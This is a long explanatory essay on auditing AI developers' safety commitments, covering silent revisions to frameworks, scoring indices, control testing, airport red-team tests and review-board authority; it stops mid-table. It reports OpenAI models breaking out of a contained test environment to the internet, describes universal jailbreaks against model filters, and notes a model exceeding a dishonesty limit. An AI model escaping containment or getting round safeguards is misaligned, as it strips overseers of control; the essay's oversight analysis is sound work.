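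People can also disagree about what triggers a commitment. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classed its cybersecurity capability as High. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, argued that under the Preparedness Framework this classification required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not.

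In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that two outside commentators found the original wording clear. Gallagher also reports that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure how long a model can work independently. If that is right, OpenAI's interpretation makes the safeguard depend on something the company can't reliably detect, which is a design fault whichever reading of the wording is correct.

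### Scoring whole frameworks

Several groups have scored commitments using readings like these. Some of their criteria test only whether an element is present, while others test its effect.

In 2024 Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric of seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but did not grade any company. At least one criterion, robustness, concerns a commitment's effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues objected that such broad criteria don't specify which practices would satisfy them. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can find the point of disagreement.

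Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined best score was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

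Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. The criteria can also miss a person or group that does a risk officer's job without the title.

Their criteria for thresholds come closer to testing whether a commitment works. A company should pair a measure of danger with a measure of how well its safeguards work, and explain why meeting the safeguard target keeps the remaining risk tolerable. For the invented commitment about biological weapons, the company would state how much help a model may give a novice before it needs filters, what share of attacks the filters must stop, and why that is enough. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This gap is more serious for a checker than a missing risk officer, because without a stated tolerance the checker has no standard for judging the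 safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that a framework scoring high on their 65 criteria would also do well on broad ones such as robustness. The Ontario hospitals give some reason to doubt this.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

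| Domain | What the indicators mainly test | Best grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Practice: tests the company has carried out | C+ |
| Current harms | Effect: benchmark results and incidents, plus some policies | B- |
| Safety frameworks | Presence: what the published framework contains | B- |
| Existential safety | Presence of a strategy, with some practice, such as research | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | Presence of structures and policies, with some record of conduct | B |
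| Information sharing | Presence: disclosures, signatures and public positions | B+ |

Even the current harms domain doesn't test whether a framework works. It covers benchmarks of how models behave in standard tests and incidents such as lawsuits over users' suicides, while the frameworks mostly concern rarer and larger disasters. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks, but both received a D- in the frameworks domain, partly because they had signed general safety commitments and had dedicated safety teams.

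This index was the source for news reports in July 2026 that AI companies had weakened their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) credits it by name. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), published the same day, refers to "a new third-party review", which is almost certainly this index. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do.

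Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Both points are reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of a framework.

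An overall grade can also hide a change of this kind. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition that criticised it for weakening its commitment to pause. The experts also praised its newer framework for describing threats in more detail.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted changes to safety commitments by tracing 710 of them through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu also compared each revision with the company's own account of it, such as a changelog or an announcement.

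Each commitment in the older version was kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document, and the newer version might add others. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength or consequence, or what the company will disclose. Zhu then asks whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the company announced the change. If the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it, the company partly announced the change. If it does neither, the change is silent. The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

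- **Strict rate** = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- **Lenient rate** = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer makes ten material changes. Its changelog describes four properly, leaves out three, and names only the subject of the other three, as in "we have updated our testing schedule" when the tests have gone from monthly to yearly. The strict rate counts both the changes left out and those named only by subject, so it is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the changes left out, so it is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

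The result depends on what counts as one change. If one of the omitted changes deleted a paragraph containing three promises, a checker could count it as three changes. The total would then be twelve changes, five of them silent, and the rates would rise to 67% and 42% for the same revision.

| Zhu's main results | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Silent changes, strict rate | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| Silent changes, lenient rate | 118 of 392 | 30% |
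| Traced changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| Weakenings that were silent, strict rate | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strengthenings that were silent, strict rate | 28 of 54 | 52% |

The two overall rates cover only the eight revisions for which the company published an account. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so it has no rate, even though its readers learned the least. When Zhu counted by document section instead of by commitment, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

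The 75% figure covers all twelve revisions but excludes 173 commitments that the companies added, 57 of them in Meta's revision. With those included, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. The companies therefore added commitments as well as weakening them, but the finding still holds, because a new promise to publish a report can't replace a lost promise to hold back a model.

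The difference between 70% and 52% almost disappears on the lenient reading, under which companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether. The difference arises mainly because companies more often mentioned the subject of a weakening without revealing which way the commitment had moved. For example, when Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve, it described the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". Google DeepMind reported that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions in the revision that removed the 2x.

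Zhu thinks this pattern fits decoupling, because an organisation that displays a formal structure to outsiders has reason to describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. The vague changelog entries fit that explanation, but people who believed in the new version and were describing its aims could also have written them, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

Longer accounts were not much better than short ones. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave less unannounced, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most complete form is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, though it doesn't show which edits matter. Zhu traced one redlined revision by Anthropic and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose accounts omitted two.

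### How far to trust the count

A version of Anthropic's Claude coded the changes first, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. No one else coded the changes independently by hand. As a check, the same model repeated the whole task three times without seeing the earlier answers. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three runs agreed closely on whether a change was material (alphas of 0.92 to 0.94) and less closely on whether the company had announced it, where that question arose (0.76 to 0.80).

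Zhu reread the 249 rows on which any run had disagreed with the existing answer, and fresh copies of the model then coded those rows blind. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. On announcements, their alphas against Zhu's answers were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly.

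Rechecking lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The claim that companies fail to announce most changes clearly is therefore reasonably reliable, but any exact figure for how many they omit entirely is much less so. The finding that most traced changes were weakenings held up under every check.

These checks show that several readers can apply Zhu's rules similarly, but not that the rules are right. Zhu wrote the rules and also settled the disputes. All the model coders were Anthropic models, and Anthropic's two traced revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes, so it would help to add human coders with no stake in the result. Zhu has released the materials they would need. No comparable figure exists for other regulated documents, so nobody can tell whether 64% is unusually high. The rate also gives every change equal weight, so a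 lost footnote counts as much as a lost promise to stop a release.

### Comparing conduct with the text

Public documents can sometimes show whether a company kept a commitment. Gallagher describes a simple case at xAI, which published its 50% limit on MASK dishonesty in August 2025. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. An outsider can judge that claim by checking whether the framework contains such an exemption.

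Gallagher's case against Google relies more on inference. Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test. Google said this version ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 31.1%. It said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to Deep Think, and later that it had also run additional ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, Gallagher suspected that Deep Think had already been using it. That is plausible, but only Google's records could confirm it.

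The Midas Project made its most detailed complaint in September 2026. In May OpenAI had published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations, including those under a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI defines three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation.

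*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project looked for these tiers in the safety reports for the models OpenAI had released since May. It found none in the reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

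OpenAI's reply is reasonable for some of the risks. The company assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and put Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks. The two documents also overlap. For instance, the second tier for biological weapons is close to the Preparedness Framework's threshold for helping novices, so a reader could roughly translate one result into the other.

The strongest part of the Midas Project's complaint is that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss-of-control risk. OpenAI had recent reason to take that risk seriously. In July, the company disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and reached the internet.

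OpenAI's wording can be used to support either side. It writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, which is a top-rung commitment. But it also writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

Forlini and the Midas Project have shown that the published reports omitted the tiers, but OpenAI may still have assigned them privately. To show a breach, a critic would need to establish either that OpenAI never assigned the tiers or that it had a duty to publish them. A regulator could settle the first point by asking for the internal assessments, but an outsider can only argue the second.

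A reader also has to know which document a company will be held to. Gallagher says that Anthropic, like OpenAI, wrote a separate document to satisfy California's law, much thinner than its voluntary policy. An auditor could find that Anthropic had followed the thinner document perfectly and still learn little about whether it kept the better-known promises in its voluntary policy.

### What documents cannot show

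The Future of Life Institute had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful, because it couldn't verify them. It did not grade how well companies protect their models' weights, since they rarely disclose enough to judge. It also struggled to distinguish a company with poor safeguards from one that publishes little about good ones. Companies can also withdraw documents they have published. Anthropic's compliance document contains a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside can check whether the changelog is complete.

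Close reading is better at finding failures than at confirming success. If a board can only advise, or a trigger depends on an ability that nobody can measure, a reader can see that the commitment might not stop a release even if everyone follows it. A reader of Meta's newer wording can confirm that Meta has promised to have strong evidence that its mitigations withstand attack, but somebody has to test the mitigations to find out whether they do.

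## How to test a safeguard in operation

Financial auditors test whether a safeguard is adequate and, separately, whether people follow it. *AS 2201*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors, is the American standard for auditing a listed company's internal controls. These are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Under this standard, auditors test both the design of a control and its operation.

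### Design tests and operating tests

In an operating test, the auditor checks whether a control runs as prescribed and whether the person running it has the competence and authority to do so. The auditor assumes both in a design test, and works out whether the control would then prevent or catch a serious error.

A developer might commit that "no model that crosses the biological-weapons threshold is released until a review board confirms the safeguards". A design test checks whether the board receives the full test report, has a standard for refusing, and controls the release system. An operating test checks whether every model over the threshold last year reached the board before customers could use it. If engineers release models without telling the board, the safeguard fails in operation, even if the board's standard is excellent. A lax standard is a design fault, which regular board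 meetings don't fix.

Security auditors sell tests of a safeguard's design and of its operation as different products. A company that handles other firms' data often gives its customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines controls such as those for security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they operated over a period, according to AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports*. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* says this period is commonly twelve months and advises anyone handed a Type 1 report to ask why the company chose it. There can be a good reason, such as a recent merger that changed the controls. Similarly, an AI developer that set up its review board last month has no record of the board's work to test yet.

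The PCAOB also says that it takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. If the developer released even one dangerous model without the board's approval, the tester has found a failure. A year without such a release is much weaker evidence that the control works, especially if few models crossed the threshold. Auditors may still call a control effective if it has occasionally failed, because they seek reasonable assurance rather than certainty. That tolerance is more appropriate for accounts, which a company can correct and reissue, than for the release of a model that can help someone start an epidemic.

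Before the test, somebody has to write down what would count as success. Bunn, Dunford and Marshall, who inspect North Sea oil platforms for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, report in *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model* (2025) that companies usually have performance standards for equipment, such as how fast a valve must close, but seldom for the critical tasks that staff perform. They recommend specifying who detects the problem, who decides and who acts, how competent each must be, how quickly they must start and finish, and how much deviation is acceptable.

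For the invented commitment, a standard might give the head of testing two working days to send the board any result above the threshold. A tester can then check whether that deadline was met. Without a standard, the company can explain away almost any outcome afterwards.

### Interviews, records and re-performance

The PCAOB ranks four ways to test a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective.

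Interviews are more useful as part of a walk-through. In a financial audit, this means following one transaction from its start to its entry in the accounts, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff. At an AI developer, the tester would follow one model from its first dangerous-capability test to its public release, which takes a few days. At each step, the tester would ask the person responsible what they did and what they would have done if the result had been worse. This is a good way to find gaps in the procedure, such as an engineer who can release models but has never heard of the board. The company can make the procedure look better than it is by coaching its staff or offering a model whose release went smoothly, so the tester should choose both the model and the people to interview. Even then, a single walk-through can't establish how often the procedure works.

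Records can cover a whole year. The tester checks that the dates of the test report, the board's decision and the release fall in the right order. The tester should start from the release system's logs and look for a board decision to match each release, because starting from the board's minutes would miss any model released without the board's decision.

This method takes little work if the company has kept good records. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes that every control on an AI agent have a named owner and specified evidence that it ran. In Koch's example, an agent needs a person's approval for any purchase over €5,000, and each approval adds an entry with the time and the requester's identity to a log that nobody can alter. A company could log its board's votes in the same way.

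Small samples can easily miss violations. If a developer made forty releases in a year and two skipped the board, a tester who picks ten at random has only a 44% chance of finding at least one of those two. With so few releases, it makes sense to check them all. Records can also be false, as the video from the Danish operating room showed. Even accurate records have limits, and Koch warns that showing a guardrail ran doesn't prove it made anything safe.

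Re-performance, in which the tester repeats the work and compares the answers, addresses part of that problem. A second team could run the dangerous-capability tests on the same model, or a second panel could judge the same safety report without knowing what the board decided. If the panel refuses a model that the board approved, the tester has found a disagreement that a signature would not show. But this method needs scarce experts, access to the model and a lot of computing time. The company also controls the inputs. If its report left out a bad result, the second panel will probably make the same mistake as the board, so the tester should work from the raw test outputs wherever possible.

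### Planted cases and drills

All of those methods depend on the cases the safeguard has already faced. If no dangerous model reached the board last year, its records can't show whether it would have refused one. A tester can avoid this problem by planting a case with a known fault and seeing whether anyone catches it. For example, the tester might send the board a realistic report on a fictional model whose filters a novice could get past. Investigators have tested research ethics boards in a similar way.

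Airport security routinely uses planted cases. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes software that adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags to see whether the operator calls for a search. This allows huge numbers of tests without anyone carrying a weapon, but it tests only whether the operator recognizes the image, not whether the search would have found a real bomb. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening, also got less from these tests than it could have, because every year from 2009 to 2014 some airports failed to report their results.

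Planted cases have to be convincing, which takes skill and makes testing a board this way expensive. Someone also has to make sure that a fictional report doesn't delay a real release or get a real model approved. Staff can defeat the test by learning to recognise the fakes. A safeguard can also pass by refusing everything, so the tester should include sound cases and count how many it wrongly refuses.

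A drill tests how people respond to a problem, including how long they take. For example, a tester might report a new way around a model's filters on a Friday evening and time how long the company takes to fix it. An announced drill shows what staff can do when they are ready, and it is a relatively safe way to find faults such as an emergency contact who has left the company. An unannounced drill is better evidence of what would happen on an ordinary day, but it disrupts people's work, and frequent false alarms may teach them to respond slowly.

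The main way to game an unannounced drill is to find out about it beforehand. A few people must know, so that they can stop it if it goes wrong, but they should not include anyone whose performance it measures. The date should also vary, because staff who expect a drill in the second week of October can be ready that week and unprepared the rest of the year. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year for the same reason.

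### Real demands and near misses

Real events test a safeguard under pressures that are hard to simulate, such as an important launch that the chief executive has already promised to investors. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that the authority to stop an AI system is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested that authority. They would rather a developer admit that it has not yet stopped anything than describe a process for doing so.

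An incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows why response time should be measured separately. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a brief from a scientific panel set up by the UN, engineers saw signs of the problem in May but did not understand their wider significance until an audit in July. The account gives only the months, so the delay could have been about one to three months.

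If a tester had asked in June whether the company monitored these systems, it could truthfully have said yes. Detection requires noticing a sign and understanding that it matters, and the delay was in understanding. A drill that begins with a clear alarm would miss this kind of delay. To measure it, the tester would have to plant an ambiguous sign among ordinary data and time how long someone takes to recognise the problem and tell a person who can act.

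Some real demands do lead to a stop. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident.

Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. Suppose an engineer happens to notice, an hour before a launch, that the board hasn't voted, and no harm follows. The company should record this as a failure of the board's control over releases, not a success, because the engineer noticed by luck. This follows the PCAOB's rule, which is to judge a weakness by whether a serious error could reasonably have got through, regardless of whether one did.

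Studying real events requires little beyond honest records and time to investigate. However, nobody can schedule them, and people investigate only the ones they notice. A company can also make its record look better by classifying incidents as minor. For a safeguard against a rare disaster, unannounced planted cases are therefore usually the best way to measure how well it works, while real events are better for revealing what the planted cases missed.

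### What the numbers can support

Suppose that a developer's tests detect 90% of dangerous models, that the board decides to block 80% of those detected, and that staff carry out 95% of its decisions. The share of dangerous models that the company actually blocks is:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684, or about 68%

Nearly a third get through, although no single step looks terrible. Improving the board's rate would help more than improving how reliably staff carry out decisions. Raising the board's rate from 80% to 90% would bring the total to 77%, while making staff carry out every decision would bring it only to 72%.

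Multiplying the rates is correct if each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous step. If three teams measured the three steps separately, on different cases, multiplying them also requires assuming that models that are hard to detect are no harder than others to judge. Without that assumption, the overall rate could be anywhere from 65%, if every failure falls on a different model, to 80%, if the failures overlap as much as possible.

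Suppose a safeguard catches all thirty planted cases. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero, because an imperfect safeguard can catch all thirty by chance. If it misses a share *p* of cases, the chance that it catches thirty in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. A tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the safeguard misses no more than about 9.5% of cases.

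| Planted cases, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the safeguard had missed just one of the thirty, the limit would rise to about 15%.

These figures assume that the planted cases resemble real ones, that the cases are independent, and that the safeguard stays the same. Thirty rewordings of a single trick provide closer to one case's worth of evidence than thirty. Attackers also don't choose their methods at random. A filter with a 9.5% average miss rate might stop nine kinds of attack completely and let nearly all of the tenth kind through, and attackers will look for the tenth. They can also try repeatedly. At a 9.5% miss rate, twenty independent attempts have an 86% chance of at least one success.

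Adding a second check helps less than people tend to expect. If two checks each miss 200 of 1,000 dangerous models and their misses are unrelated, the second check will miss a fifth of the 200 that got past the first, so 40 models, or 4%, get past both. But if half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading test report that both rely on, both checks miss those 100 models. Each misses another 100 for its own reasons, and about ten of these overlap by chance, so 110 models, or 11%, get past both. If only a tenth of the misses are shared, 20 models get past both checks because of the shared cause and about 32 by chance, or roughly 5% in total. A tester can estimate the overlap by putting the same planted cases through both checks.

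All these assumptions are harder to meet for rare disasters. A board that decides ten cases a year can't be tested with 3,000 planted ones, and after three years of tests its members, its standard and the models will have changed. Nobody has a collection of real catastrophes to base realistic cases on, either. The calculations are useful for finding the weakest step and for rejecting a claim of near-perfect protection based on thirty successes, but they can't show that the chance of a disaster is one in a million.

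### Undercover tests at American airports

For years, government testers have tried to carry hidden weapons and imitation bombs through American airport checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News, citing officials briefed on the results, reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests. The official numbers are secret, but in *TSA*, Roth (2015), the inspector general responsible, described to Congress the design of what appears to be the same round. Auditors got consistent results at eight airports of different sizes. They tested the checkpoint as a whole, and found failures in the equipment, the procedures and the screeners' work.

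Roth said that the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, although ABC News called them "Red Teams". That makes the result worse, because a terrorist could prepare at least as well. Seventy tests were enough to show that the screening rarely caught weapons, since with only three catches, the true catch rate was very unlikely to be above about 11%. Even if all seventy weapons had been caught, the true miss rate could still have been as high as about 4%.

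A later comparison shows that a test can be less reliable when staff know about it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of the next. Teams from TSA headquarters and teams from the airports' own staff had run the same test scenarios. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught fewer of the headquarters teams' items than of the airport teams' items, and the gap was larger than TSA's rules allowed. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were close enough to meet TSA's standard.

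GAO's investigators saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing was standing at the checkpoint. At another, a screener told them that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Leaks may not explain the whole gap. About eighty local teams assembled their own test items, partly from non-standard materials, and some items may have been easier to find. Defense Daily reported that in an earlier test of access to secure areas, TSA officials had circulated the test methods and a description of one tester.

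A separate TSA office had redesigned its tests to prevent this. It chose airports at random and told each airport's security director just before the tests began. Its testers went through several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word of a test spreads quickly. One scenario involved 280 tests. The office also decided in advance which results it would exclude, so that nobody could drop an embarrassing one later. An AI developer could copy nearly all of this at modest cost.

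Keeping tests secret doesn't help if they cover the wrong threats. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included twenty attacks that might come through the faster lanes for trusted travellers. The following year, its other testing office used thirty scenarios, and only one involved those lanes. Officials there had chosen the scenarios mainly by their own judgement of which procedures screeners tended to get wrong.

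Testers have also found problems faster than officials have fixed them. By September 2018, testers had referred nine vulnerabilities to a special process for resolving them, and TSA had formally resolved none. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. GAO reported later in 2019 that TSA's parent department had since added deadlines. A 2017 round of undercover tests still had a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to an unnamed source in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017).

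In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department had restricted a key finding from its latest tests to thirteen people, none of them leaders of TSA, the agency that was supposed to fix the problem. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls undercover testing pointless when nobody has to act on the results. A developer should therefore decide, before any test begins, who will receive the result, who must respond and by when.

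### Testing a model's filters

Technical safeguards are easier to test than boards, because a tester can attack the same filter thousands of times without its getting suspicious. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommend that developers work through five steps when they evaluate protections against misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. A rule that users may not seek help with weapons becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent, for example, a novice from getting that help.
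2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting dangerous answers, some keep dangerous people from becoming users, and others keep these protections working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient. This can come from people who try to break them, from fixed sets of test questions, or from automated attacks, and outsiders should either produce some of it or review it.
4. Plan when to test again, since people keep discovering new jailbreaks.
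5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to.

Fixed questions are the cheapest kind of evidence, but also the easiest to game, because a developer can train its filter on them. Tests by skilled attackers who adapt to what they see are closer to the real threat. The institute's principles don't cover the theft of a model's weights, so a developer needs separate tests for that.

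A universal jailbreak is a general method for getting past a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's summary of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the time the institute's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly fortyfold increase. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

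The time or money needed to break a safeguard is a better measure than its miss rate, because attackers can keep trying until something works. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break may be enough to stop most novices working alone. Protection also varies between companies. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two withstood the attacks, and the testers broke the other two for under $300 each.

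Comparing results between testers is harder. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research group GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. A jailbreak that takes one team three hours to find might take another three days. The time to find a jailbreak also applies only to the first attacker. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, a novice can copy it in minutes, so a developer also has to show how quickly it finds and fixes published jailbreaks.

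## Checking a review board

A review board decides too few cases to be tested in bulk, as a filter can be. Checking a board therefore depends more on working out what it needs in order to do its job, and on looking at what happened the few times the board mattered.

### What a board needs

Developers set up review boards to find errors, resist commercial pressure and block bad decisions, and a board can be good at one of these and bad at another. To find errors, it needs good information and members who understand it. It may not need formal power, because engineers will often fix a fault once someone points it out. To resist pressure, it needs members who lose nothing if a launch is delayed. To block a decision, it needs authority over the release and enough time to reach a view before the release date. A panel of outside scientists that meets quarterly and publishes its advice could find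 errors that nobody inside had noticed without ever stopping a model's release.

| Condition | What to examine | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The papers that members received, and the dates | The team that wants the launch wrote the only summary |
| Competence | The questions that members asked | Nobody asked how the testers got their results |
| Authority | Who can overrule a refusal | The chief executive can approve the release alone |
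| Independence | Who appoints, pays and dismisses members | Members' bonuses depend on the launch |
| Time | Days between receiving the papers and deciding | The company announced the launch date before the board met |

An auditor can check what a review board is told by going through the company's own records of incidents, failed tests and launches, and finding out which of them reached the board and when. The auditor can then compare the board's papers with the raw test results to see whether the papers left out or softened anything.

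A review board's authority is worth little if somebody can dismiss its members for using it. A chief executive who can't overrule the board but can replace it can still get approval, with a short delay. A checker should ask who could reverse a refusal, who could remove the people who refused, and what happened to the last person who objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection that an objector needs to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without being punished.

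The best evidence of a board's influence is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. The checker compares each proposal the board received with the final decision. Suppose a board considered twelve releases last year and five changed. The company ran extra tests on one model, delayed another by three weeks, limited access to a third, and reworded the documentation for the other two. Only the first three changes made a real difference. The challenge also has to come before the decision. An objection written up afterwards shows that a member had doubts, but not that the doubts could have changed the decision.

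If a release bypassed the board, the checker should find out how the board learned of it, who had to explain it, and what the company did to prevent a repeat. The company's response to a harmless bypass probably shows whether it relies on its board, because a company that does would treat the bypass as a serious failure rather than shrug it off.

### *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to answer questions like these in public. Their October 2026 paper, *Who Can Say No?*, defines control as the ability of particular people and institutions to notice that something is seriously wrong, object to the decision, and stop or restrict the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those people and institutions must also be accountable for failing to act when they should have. A board that can only warn or recommend has no control by this definition.

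They distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can stop the AI system, from institutional control, which is whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. (They don't list competence separately, which seems a mistake, because a well-informed and independent board can still misread a test result.) A developer's answer about its own institutional control must contain four things:

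- **A named person** who owned the decision. A committee or a job title isn't enough.
- **A date** on which the arrangement took effect, or will.
- **A number** that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged.
- **A stop** that someone has used, or has tested in front of independent observers, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

The most important evidence is a case where the board stopped the company from going ahead with something. A company could easily supply a name, a date and a number for a board with no influence, but it would struggle to fake such a case convincingly.

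They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score. Frequent stops might mean that the reviewers are alert, or that the teams they review are letting too much bad work through. They think a better measure of control is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed.

To make that number checkable, they propose that every important decision leave a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary that names the decision's owner but not the challengers, whose names would stay with an independent supervisor so that junior staff could object safely. The records would have to cover choices made before a release as well as the release itself, because choices such as which tests to run and which incidents to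 class as minor can determine the outcome before the board meets.

Rosenbacke and colleagues' other main idea is that developers should publish two clocks for each new generation of model. One measures the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the other measures how long an independent team takes to complete a review whose contents the team fixed in advance. Suppose one model takes 120 days to build and 40 to check, and its successor takes 80 to build and 60 to check. The ratio of checking time to building time has risen from one third to three quarters, which suggests that checking is falling behind. Neither ratio is dangerous in itself, and Rosenbacke and colleagues say that no natural threshold exists.

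A developer that falls behind accumulates what they call review debt, meaning it starts training or releasing the next model before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. Each developer would therefore also publish a rule for what it must finish before its next major step, such as resolving certain open questions or explicitly accepting them. This rule determines when the pressure shown by the clocks requires a pause.

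A developer could game all of this, for example by starting the building clock late or by writing the review so narrowly that the awkward questions fall outside it. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep the clocks, but until one exists the developer would keep its own. A review could also be shorter because the reviewers had become better, more numerous or more careless, and its length alone wouldn't show which.

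Nobody has tried the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with management theory and a list of fifty older institutions, from referees to quarantine, but they accept that neither shows it would work. They chose the fifty as illustrations, so the list can't show how often such arrangements fail. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. A checker can still use their questions, such as who could have stopped a particular release, whether or not the clocks are a good idea.

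### The bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The three best-known developers have each given a formal role to a body, or at least to a person.

| Body | Power on paper | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
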